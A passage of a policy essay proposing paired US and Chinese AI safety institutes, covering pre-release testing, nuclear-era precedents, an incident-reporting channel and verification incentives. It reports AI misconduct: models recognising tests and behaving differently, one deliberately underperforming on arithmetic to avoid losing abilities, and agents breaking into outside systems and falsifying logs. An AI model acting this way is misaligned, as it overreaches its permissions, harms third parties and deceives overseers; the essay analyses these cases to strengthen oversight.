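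These findings are serious, but China could easily dismiss them. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American companies. CAISI also compared the models' costs and counted how often they repeated Chinese government narratives, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. If Chinese staff had helped choose the tests and rerun some of them, the safety findings would have been much harder for China to dismiss.

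Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so American testers can examine those models without permission. Chinese testers can't do this with the best American models, because the leading American developers mostly keep their weights private, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its service in China. Equal access before release would therefore give China more new information than it would give the United States. An American negotiator could reasonably ask why her country should make concessions for information it can mostly get without an agreement.

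One argument for signing is that the United States now gets Chinese open models only after they are published, which is too late. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can withdraw it, but nobody can recall a published file, so early testing matters more for open models. Chinese companies could also stop publishing their models, and some already keep their largest ones closed. The advantage that makes American officials reluctant to sign could disappear within a year or two, and then they would want the agreement.

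### Who gets in before release

In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the companies released them. Two governments can therefore examine an unreleased closed model together, at least when they are allies and its developer volunteers.

The rival states' institutes would need different levels of access to a model. The institute in the developer's country could test a version without safeguards, read the reasoning the model writes before answering, and perhaps train it further to see what it could do if misused. The other institute might only be able to send questions to the version about to go on sale. This restriction would also limit how much its staff learned about building dangerous capabilities.

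Even from questions, a Chinese tester near Washington would learn that an American company was about to release a model and roughly how good it was, which would be valuable to a competitor. The institutes could hold the second test in the last few days before release, but a company would be reluctant to cancel a launch on two days' notice. Testing a week or two before release seems a better compromise, with the testers banned from talking to companies until the launch.

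Outside evaluators may soon have closer access to AI companies than either institute would. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Evaluators working inside a company can watch how employees use a model months before it goes on sale, and can notice problems that nobody has written a test for.

Neither government is likely to let the rival's nationals do this job. The twin institutes could instead rely on evaluators from the company's own country, and the rival's institute could check that they get the access they were promised. The agreement would have to require companies to give this access, because a company that has only pledged it can end the arrangement when the evaluators become inconvenient.

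### When a model recognises a test

Testers want to know how a model behaves when nobody is testing it, but many tests look artificial. For example, an agent may find a convenient password in a nearly empty folder, or receive emails in which everyone explains their motives. In a 2025 experiment, Joe Needham and colleagues showed leading models records of both tests and real use. The best models could tell the two apart much better than chance, though not quite as well as people could.

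Some models also change how they behave when tested. Apollo Research, a British group that tests AI, found in 2024 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave wrong answers to arithmetic questions after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities.

Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and does something forbidden in 5% of its real jobs, but never when it recognises a test. Testers would see the forbidden behaviour in 1% of their runs, and in 100 runs they would have a 37% chance of not seeing it at all. If the model recognised no tests, that chance would be less than 1%.

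Repeating the test doesn't help here, because both institutes would run the same tasks, the model would recognise them as tests equally often, and both would get the same reassuring 1%. Their agreement would show that the home institute had reported honestly, but not that the model was safe.

Testers have some partial remedies. They can build tests from records of real work, which evaluators inside a company could supply. They can also look for signs inside the model that it has recognised a test, suppress them, and see whether its behaviour changes. When Anthropic did this with a model in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. This second method requires access to the weights, so only the home institute could use it, and the rival would have to trust its account.

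Whether a model recognizes a test matters less when testers want to know what it can do. A model that completes a hacking task has shown that it can, even if it didn't think the task was real. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have failed on purpose. The institutes could therefore treat success at a dangerous task as strong evidence that a model has the capability, and failure as only weak evidence that it doesn't. They would also need reports of anything that went wrong after testing.

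### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

The United States and Russia have exchanged warnings through two matching offices for almost forty years. In the early 1980s, American senators, including Sam Nunn and John Warner, wanted a better way to stop an accident or misunderstanding from starting a nuclear war. Some early proposals had American and Soviet officers working together in one crisis centre. The negotiators settled on separate national offices instead, and the countries signed the agreement in September 1987.

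The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers opened the next year. The American one is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defence. Each country chooses and pays its own staff, including duty officers who work around the clock. The centres have no common board, although the agreement provides for the two sides to meet regularly. The presidents have a separate hotline for crises.

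Most of the work is routine. Under a 1988 agreement, each side tells the other at least 24 hours before it launches a long-range ballistic missile, giving the planned date, launch area and impact area. Arms treaties added many other notices, for example when a missile moved to another base. Each type of notice lists the same items in the same order, so the officer who receives it doesn't have to interpret diplomatic prose.

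The United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notices under New START between 2011 and early 2023, or almost six a day. Most were routine, and this steady traffic was useful because it gave staff constant practice and would reveal a broken line or an absent officer within hours rather than during a crisis.

Traffic has since fallen, because Russia stopped sending most New START notices when it suspended the treaty in 2023 and the United States followed that June. Both said they would keep announcing missile launches, and the 1988 agreement didn't expire with New START. In November 2024, Russia warned the United States through the centres about 30 minutes before firing a new type of missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin said the missile's shorter range meant no warning was required, so Russia evidently wanted to keep Washington from mistaking the launch for a more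 serious attack.

The centres have been less useful for computer attacks. In 2013 the two countries agreed to use them for messages about cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the Obama administration sent one to complain about Russian interference in the American election. The message arrived, but the exchange did not settle who was responsible. AI incidents will usually resemble hacks, which a state can deny indefinitely, more than missile launches, which both sides' satellites can see.

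### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments have agreed on much less. When they agreed on the AI incident channel in September 2026, they also set the next round of their AI dialogue for November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026) and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). It wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

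That was still unclear two months later, on 17 November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident or what either side should do after an alert. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi told Trump in Shenzhen two days later that their countries should coordinate more closely against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, a statement of intent that added no procedure.

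Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue in September, during trade talks in the United States. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led it. The next was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan that says both sides had confirmed the date. It is unclear whether the meeting took place, and neither government appears to have published an account of it by early December.

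Preparations for the dialogue run through the trade talks, so a quarrel over tariffs or chips could delay work on the channel. Giving the channel its own staff and budget would be safer. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted by VOA, thinks it would probably need dedicated technical staff. They could work in the existing safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies, so twin institutes would be a natural place for each side's staff.

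The staff would also need a duty to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call. A line that one side uses only when it chooses to is of little help in an emergency. If the staff exchanged routine messages in a fixed format, as the nuclear centres do, silence would be easier to notice and harder to excuse.

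### Two incidents and a rule

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. According to VOA, nearly 700 agents took part during what was supposed to be a safety exercise, and they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. METR, an American testing organisation, investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the exercise was scored.

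The month before, an OpenAI model had entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service, also during internal training and evaluation. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. Australia disclosed the breach only after the attack on Hugging Face.

Whether the United States should have told China about either depends on the rule. VOA reports three experts' views of what the channel might cover, which give different answers when read as rules:

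| What the channel would cover | Hugging Face | Medicare service |
|---|---|---|
| An agent gains unauthorised access to internet resources in either country (Triolo) | Yes | No, it was in Australia |
| Serious physical or economic harm, such as shutting down a hospital (Kyle Chan, Brookings) | Probably not | No |
| Accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research (Melanie Sisson, Brookings) | Yes | Yes |

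Chan's rule would produce few messages, and most of them would deserve a minister's attention. But it would miss the earlier, smaller incident in June, which could have been a warning. The agents that entered a statistics service did little apparent damage, but they had left the systems they were supposed to stay in. If they had entered a Chinese government portal instead, officials in Beijing might well have thought they were under attack.

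A better trigger would be an agent entering a computer system outside its developer's control, without permission and without the developer intending it. The amount of damage and the system's location wouldn't matter. Both incidents would then count. Agents meant to attack someone would need a separate rule, which governments may be less keen to write because their own intelligence services might use such agents.

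The developer should have the first duty to report, because it has the records. It would tell its own government, which would tell the other government through the channel. Triolo thinks both countries would first need to make their major AI companies report serious incidents at home. The United States has no such federal requirement. A California law in force since January 2026 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. China already gives most network operators four hours to report a major cybersecurity incident, but that rule mainly covers harm to Chinese networks, not break-ins abroad by Chinese AI agents.

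A broader duty has some Chinese support. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, has suggested mandatory incident reports for AI like those in civil aviation, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*.

The hardest part of setting a reporting deadline is deciding when it starts to run. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Even a rule that sounds strict, giving a developer 24 hours from the moment it knew, would have meant that China heard on 21 July, ten days after the attack began and five days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

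A victim's disclosure could also start the notice period. If Hugging Face had reason to suspect AI agents when it disclosed the attack, the American institute could have sent a short notice by 17 July saying that unidentified agents had broken into a company. It could then have asked every large developer to check whether its agents were involved, and the Chinese institute could have done the same in China. A second institute would have been useful here because on 17 July nobody outside OpenAI could be sure which country the agents came from.

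The notices could come in three stages:

- within 24 hours, the type of system affected, whether the agents are still active, and a telephone number;
- within three days, the developer's name if known, what the agents were supposed to be doing, and what has stopped them;
- within a month, a report with enough records for the other side to check the main claims.

The agents at Hugging Face falsified logs, so a developer's own logs may be worthless as evidence, even if everyone at the company is honest. Investigators would need records that the agents couldn't change, such as those kept by the victim or by the company that runs the data centre.

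In the Medicare case, Australia isn't a party to the channel, and it would not want Washington to tell Beijing about a flaw in a government website before anyone had fixed it. The first notice should therefore go to Australia. Washington could tell China that an American agent had entered a foreign government's system, without naming the country or describing the flaw until later. This seems enough for safety, since China would mainly need to know what the agent did and how its developer lost control of it.

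A broad reporting rule would generate many messages, but the nuclear centres handled almost six a day. Governments could list minor incidents weekly but would report at once anything that might affect the other country. News of an incident involving nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders, as Sisson argues. The greater risk is that a government will stay silent because a report would reveal a new capability or embarrass a favoured company.

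### What joint staff would add to a hotline

Suppose American AI agents shut down a Chinese power station, and Washington tells Beijing it was an accident. If Chinese officials had thought an accident and an attack were equally likely, the message should barely change their minds, because Washington would say the same thing after an attack.

Now suppose that Chinese and American staff at the institute near Washington can examine the developer's records. They would confirm 90% of real accidents, but a disguised attack would fool them 20% of the time. If they confirm that this was an accident, the chance that it was an attack becomes

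(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.18

An 18% chance of an attack is still alarming, but it is much lower than 50%, and the difference might lead a government to wait another day before retaliating. These numbers are invented, and the real ones would depend on how well the staff already knew the developer's systems, which is a reason to have them run tests together before a crisis.

Relying on the institute's staff would be slower than sending a message, and an order like the one that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models in June 2026 could keep out the Chinese members. The agreement could let a few named inspectors see a fixed set of records, such as the agents' instructions and when they acted, without giving them access to the model. The first warning should always go out without waiting for the inspectors or a board vote.

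Around New Year 2000, when many people feared that computers would misread the date, about twenty Russian officers joined American officers at an air force base in Colorado to watch for missile launches. On New Year's Eve, while Russian officers were in the building, American sensors picked up short-range missiles that Russia fired at Chechnya. The arrangement lasted a few weeks and seems to have worked well.

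In June 2000 Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to set up a permanent version in Moscow. It never opened, partly because the two governments couldn't agree on who would pay taxes and who would be liable for accidents. The two national centres continued to operate.

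## Whether the two governments would accept it

The Moscow warning centre failed even with two presidents behind it. For twin institutes, American and Chinese leaders would have to agree on far more, and then get the plan past their own security officials, lawmakers and companies. The case for expecting them to do so has five premises:

1. Both governments fear some of the same harms from AI.
2. Each cares more about restraining its rival, or at least knowing what its rival is doing, than about having a lead.
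3. Each would find out about cheating in time to respond.
4. Each can make its own companies cooperate.
5. The institutes could open before AI has outgrown them.

If each premise had a 70% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be only 17%. But the premises depend on each other, because a government that was frightened enough of AI would also press its companies harder and move faster. Some versions of the institutes could also do without one of the premises. For example, institutes that only report what they find don't require either side to hold back.

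### Do they fear the same harms?

Both presidents spoke about AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Trump told the APEC summit, a meeting of Pacific leaders, that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). SI, or superintelligence, is his term for AI. He also called it "almost completely good" but said "some bad elements" need careful management. Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that China's foreign ministry also reported that Trump had called for cooperation on superintelligence, but described no agreed safety mechanism.

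Trump's words don't quite rule out twin institutes. A body with two members isn't global, and he already has a joint Board of Trade with China. An institute that could hold back an American release would clearly "control" AI, but one that only tested models and reported to both governments might not, and he could present it to voters as a way of watching China. Xi's words commit him to very little. Coordination could mean anything from a phone call to an inspection, and Xinhua's account mentions no offer to let Americans into a Chinese laboratory.

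The oral agreement on military AI was more specific. Bessent said the next day that both presidents had accepted that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this or which operations count as major. Joe Biden and Xi made a similar statement about the use of nuclear weapons in November 2024. These agreements are evidence of a shared fear, but they concern how militaries use AI, which twin institutes could not inspect.

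A sceptic could reply that the two governments use the same words for different fears. When Bessent talks about dangerous AI, he means Chinese models that hackers use in cyber attacks. Matt Sheehan, the Carnegie Endowment researcher who wrote the "AI safety in parallel" plan, says in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that China's early AI rules were mainly meant to control how AI created and spread information online. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study based on dozens of interviews, suggests that Beijing backed its safety network CnAISDA largely because it wanted a part in global discussions. Beijing's immediate priority at the time was economic growth.

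But the two governments need only a few subjects on which neither wants the other to fail, even if they rank the dangers differently. An epidemic or an AI agent that nobody can stop would threaten both countries wherever it started. Sheehan suggests sharing ways to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade a human operator. Some members of CnAISDA already test whether models will help people make dangerous chemicals.

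Cyber attacks are a worse subject, because both countries' intelligence services will want the ability that the institutes would be testing for. A mandate limited to biological and chemical weapons and loss of control would cover the concerns the two governments share, though it would leave out much of what worries each of them. The first premise seems sound if it is read this narrowly.

### What a lead is worth

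The second premise is more doubtful. In mid-November, just before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad that they are not allowed to buy. The rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

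Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule can also cover chips already abroad if their use changes. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). At the chip speed assumed earlier, that many chips would need more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. American officials evidently want to keep Chinese companies well behind the frontier, rather than level with American ones.

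The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, according to BIS (2026). Bessent, who runs the Treasury, also leads the AI dialogue with China. He has said that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In December Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, put the general policy more gently, saying that the United States was not pursuing "the strangulation of China" but did insist on a favourable balance of power in the region (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026).

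China has its own reasons to refuse a joint limit on training. A limit at today's level would preserve the American lead, and Beijing would see it as a more diplomatic version of the chip rules. It threatened countermeasures on 17 November, although its account of the summit two days later did not mention chips, according to The Straits Times.

The best reply is to drop the claim about restraint and defend the other half of the premise, that knowledge is worth having. Suppose an American company is nine months ahead of its Chinese rivals and would use three of those months for extra safety tests if it were sure of staying ahead. If its managers fear that the gap is only two months, they will skip the tests. A reliable report on the real gap from the institute near Beijing would let them run the tests without losing the lead. Sheehan makes a similar point about governments, which tend to assume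 the worst about a rival's safety work when they have no information.

But the same report could show that the gap was one month, and the company would then probably hurry. Accurate information slows a race only when it is less alarming than the rumours, and sometimes does not slow it even then. In 1961 American satellites showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than many in Washington had feared, but the United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

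American testers can already examine most leading Chinese models, so Washington might want something else in return, or Beijing might ask for chips. Sheehan, like the Brookings researchers, thinks the two sides should not bargain this way, because a country that works on safety only as a concession will do it half-heartedly. He thinks American officials should walk away if such a trade is all China wants.

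This is good advice for safety research but less convincing for inspection. Scientists can't be forced to think hard about a problem they don't care about, but a government can let inspectors in even if it does so reluctantly. The Soviet Union accepted American monitors at Votkinsk as part of a bargain over missiles, and the monitoring worked despite the quarrel over X-rays. If twin institutes ever carry out inspections, it will probably be because each side got something it wanted.

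### When cheating pays

Suppose that each government values mutual compliance at 3 points. Cheating without getting caught is worth 5 to the cheat. If the other side catches it, the agreement collapses and the cheat gets 1. With a chance p of detection, cheating is worth on average

5 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 5 − 4p

Complying is worth at least as much when 5 − 4p is no more than 3, so the chance of detection must be at least 50%. If undetected cheating is worth 9, because it might give the cheat a decisive advantage, the average becomes 9 − 8p and the chance must be at least 75%. In general, complying pays when

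p ≥ (undetected cheating − compliance) ÷ (undetected cheating − collapse)

The random visits described earlier have a 66% chance of reaching at least one of ten offending sites, which would be enough in the first case but not in the second. Inspectors would be much less likely to reach a single secret site, so the institutes would depend on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to improve the odds.

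The example leaves out false alarms. If an honest state faces a 20% chance that its rival will wrongly accuse it and the agreement will collapse, complying is worth only 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 points, which makes cheating relatively more attractive. The example also assumes that inspectors catch a cheat before it has gained anything. A state that has already trained a forbidden model when it is caught may keep the model. The table shows the chance of detection needed if late discovery leaves the cheat with 2 points instead of 1.

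| | Undetected cheating worth 5 | Undetected cheating worth 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 50% | 75% |
| 20% risk of a false alarm | 60% | 80% |
| Late detection | 67% | 86% |
| Both | 80% | 91% |

If a cheating state can keep gains worth more than 3 points, even certain detection won't deter it. For AI, this is probably the most serious objection to the third premise, because model weights that took months to produce can be copied and hidden in minutes. Inspectors would therefore need to catch a forbidden training run while it was still going.

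The institutes would also need governments that act on their findings. In July 2014 the United States formally accused Russia of breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with a new cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States didn't leave the treaty until August 2019. It had reasons to be patient, including European allies who wanted to save the treaty, but a response that took five years would be useless for AI.

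Making cheating less valuable is the more promising approach until the layered checks proposed by the RAND-led team of Baker and colleagues are ready. A state gains a great deal by secretly doing a large training run that an agreement bans. It gains less by hiding a model when the agreement only requires companies to submit finished models for testing, because it just avoids some embarrassment and keeps a secret a little longer. If that were worth 3.5 points, a 20% chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating in the basic example. So the third premise is weak for institutes that enforce limits and fairly strong for ones that test and report.

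### Can each government bind its companies?

The United States has plenty of power over its AI companies but has written little of it into safety law. In June 2026 one letter made Anthropic switch off two models for everybody. That order was meant to keep foreigners away from the models, while a joint institute would need a power to make companies give certain foreigners access. In September Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration hasn't said how it will monitor them, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the*.

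China has the more obvious powers. Its regulators already require companies to register and test models, under a system that Sheehan describes as the world's most detailed. He thinks this did not dramatically slow innovation. But the government might not use those powers against a company whose success it wanted. If a Chinese developer hid a model from the joint institute, it might have official approval, in which case the state itself would be cheating.

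An American company could fight an access order in court for months, though Congress could settle the matter with a law. So the fourth premise could become true in both countries, but it isn't true yet in the United States. Companies have let friendly governments test models before release, but that is weak evidence that they would volunteer to let in Chinese inspectors. Doing so would be much riskier, and a firm that did it alone would give its competitors an advantage.

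### Could CAISI and CnAISDA be the twins?

The two existing bodies have similar names but do different jobs. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

| | CAISSI | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Division of the US Commerce Department | Coalition of existing institutions, with unclear ties to the government |
| Staff | Government employees, with an acting director | Experts from universities, state-backed laboratories and research groups under a ministry |
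| Testing | Tests models itself | Does no testing of its own, though some members do |
| Power over companies | None to compel them | None, though Chinese regulators have such powers |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with companies | Through its members, if at all |

The Chinese column reflects what Singer and colleagues found in June 2025. They describe a body that mainly represented China abroad and advised the government. Its listed telephone number and address were both at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its members included serious testing organisations, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, but outsiders sometimes could not tell how good their tests were.

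CAISSI has the stronger legal position but seems to be struggling. AP reports that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Any Chinese partner would have had to deal with three heads of CAISSI in well under a year. CAISSI has also stopped publishing reports on how safely models perform.

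It is also unclear who directs CAISSI. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. Former officials told AP that staff had been asked to report there informally. Some critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring more money and influence. In a joint institute, a testing body close to Trump could get a decision quickly, but Beijing would have more reason to doubt its findings.

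The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, is responsible for some of the most sensitive American testing. Under an executive order of June 2026, its director sets a classified threshold for models with advanced cyber abilities and decides which models meet it. Participating companies are then asked to give the government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive the model, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The NSA's obvious Chinese counterpart would be another intelligence service, and neither could plausibly host the other's staff.

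The two governments could therefore pair CAISI and CnAISDA as contact points, but not as inspectorates. For shared tests, CAISI would need to work directly with one of the Chinese laboratories, preferably not the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is on the American Entity List. For inspections, the American half would need a new law and a civilian staff that the president couldn't easily dismiss. The Chinese half would need officials from the regulators, because the academics at Tsinghua can't order a company to admit inspectors.

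### Could the institutes open in time?

Past bodies took years to set up:

| Arrangement | First political step | Founded or working | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research institute at Laxenburg | 1966 | 1972 | 6 years |
| Brazilian-Argentine nuclear agency | 1985 | 1991 | 6 years |
| Monitors at Votkinsk and Magna | 1981, when missile talks opened | 1988 | 7 years |
| Science centre in Moscow | 1992 | 1994 | 2 years |

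AI changes a lot in six years, or even in two. METR, the group that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, estimates the length of tasks that AI agents can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it found that this length had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Two more years at that rate would make the tasks nearly 50 times as long. Six years would make them about 100,000 times as long, a figure so large that it is mostly a reason not to extend the trend that far. METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours because it has too few longer tasks. But even if progress slowed sharply, the systems the institutes inspected when they opened would probably be quite different from the models negotiators had in mind when they started.

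Most of the time shown in the table was spent on politics, so the table is less discouraging than it looks. After the American and Soviet leaders signed the missile treaty in December 1987, monitors were at the factory gates within seven months. An AI institute could begin with rented offices and a few dozen borrowed experts. It would also need less time if the founding agreement settled who could enter which places and let the staff choose the tests and replace them as models improved.

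Political approval could still take years. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. Trump could sign an executive agreement instead, but his term ends in January 2029 and a later president could cancel it. The two governments have shown they can move quickly when the commitment is vague. They agreed on the incident channel about two months after the Hugging Face attack, but two months later they still had not settled how it would work. The fifth premise therefore looks false for full inspection but plausible for a more limited arrangement.

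### Organisations that each side would lead

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed China's own alternative, a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China offered Shanghai as its home. Xi promoted the idea to APEC leaders that autumn. The proposal focused on sharing the benefits of AI with developing countries and agreeing on common rules and standards, and it included little about inspecting developers. Xi again called for shared rules and technical standards at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026, according to EconoTimes.

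On 15 November, the United States also signed a declaration with nine partners on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, according to ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* (2026). The partners include India, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not China.

Each of these groups suits its sponsor better than an equal board would. China would host the Shanghai organisation and could expect support from many developing countries, while the American group consists of partners that largely accept Washington's lead. American officials who reject "globalist" regulation are unlikely to accept standards from an organisation that China hosts. The two projects could also occupy the diplomats and technical experts that twin institutes would need.

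But neither would show Washington or Beijing what the other's laboratories were doing. Apart from safety, China might also value an equal board because it would give China the standing of America's peer. Some American officials would see that as a drawback. The Shanghai organisation and the twin institutes could coexist if the organisation wrote standards for ordinary uses of AI and the institutes tested only the most dangerous models.

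### First step: paired contact points

Since a full agreement is unlikely soon, supporters of twin institutes might do better to start small. The incident channel could be the first step if each government gave it a permanent office and the two offices kept in regular contact. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, note that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but regular contact would need little more than the two governments have already promised. It would also fit Sheehan's plan, since he thinks talks can build confidence in the other side's understanding of a risk even when neither side trusts the other's intentions.

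Military contacts are somewhat encouraging. American and Chinese defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a working group on dangerous encounters at sea met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times. The second meeting took place as the new chip rule was coming into force, so a dispute over technology doesn't necessarily end routine talks. But an agreement on preventing military accidents has moved slowly, partly because officials in the American administration disagree about it.

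The same could happen to AI contact points. The trade truce between the two countries runs until 10 January 2027, and if it lapses, either government might suspend the AI talks to show displeasure. The arrangement also depends heavily on the good relationship between the two presidents. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build enough institutional capacity that presidents don't have to intervene in every dispute. An office that keeps losing its director, or whose staff don't know whether they work for the Commerce Department or the White House, would struggle to provide that capacity.

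### Second step: shared tests

The two offices could next test the same published models and compare their results. Sheehan offers a rough rule for choosing what to share. If a technique would make a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he would want even an adversary to use it. But nobody can measure either figure that precisely in advance, and the people with the best guesses often work for the companies. Each country's own experts would therefore need to review tests for dangerous chemicals or pathogens before anyone shared them.

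Secrecy in Washington could block this step before China had a chance to object. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Officials who won't publish the framework at home are unlikely to show it to Beijing. The joint staff could write new, unclassified tests instead, but these would leave out the most worrying cyber abilities.

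In China the problem might be getting permission to share results. A Chinese laboratory that found a serious flaw in a popular Chinese model would need approval to share the finding, and officials might approve only reassuring ones. If each side published one unfavourable result about a model from its own country in the first round, that would be more valuable than a dozen rounds in which every model passed.

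### Third step: joint inspection

Inspection could start with a mixed team counting the chips at one commercial data centre in each country. This would be modest by the standards of New START, but each government would have to change its rules on what foreigners may see, and security officials on both sides would dislike the precedent.

The new chip restrictions would make even this visit awkward, because Chinese companies that rent chips abroad through intermediaries would now have as much reason as the owners of smuggled chips to avoid a team with American members. China might agree to inspections only if Washington relaxed the restrictions, and Washington would see that as rewarding a rival for accepting rules that China ought to want anyway.

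Success with the first two steps also does not guarantee the third. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers have worked as separate national offices for almost forty years without becoming a joint one. Governments may be satisfied with contact points and a few shared tests, and cite them as evidence that they have dealt with the problem. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and admits that his approach might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

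A serious accident might change what both governments would accept. Eight months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline. By then, nobody disputed whose missiles had been in Cuba, but after an AI accident the two governments might still be arguing about whose model had caused it and whether anyone had intended it. The accident would be more likely to lead to joint inspection if American and Chinese staff had already tested models together and could examine the evidence before their leaders began accusing each other.
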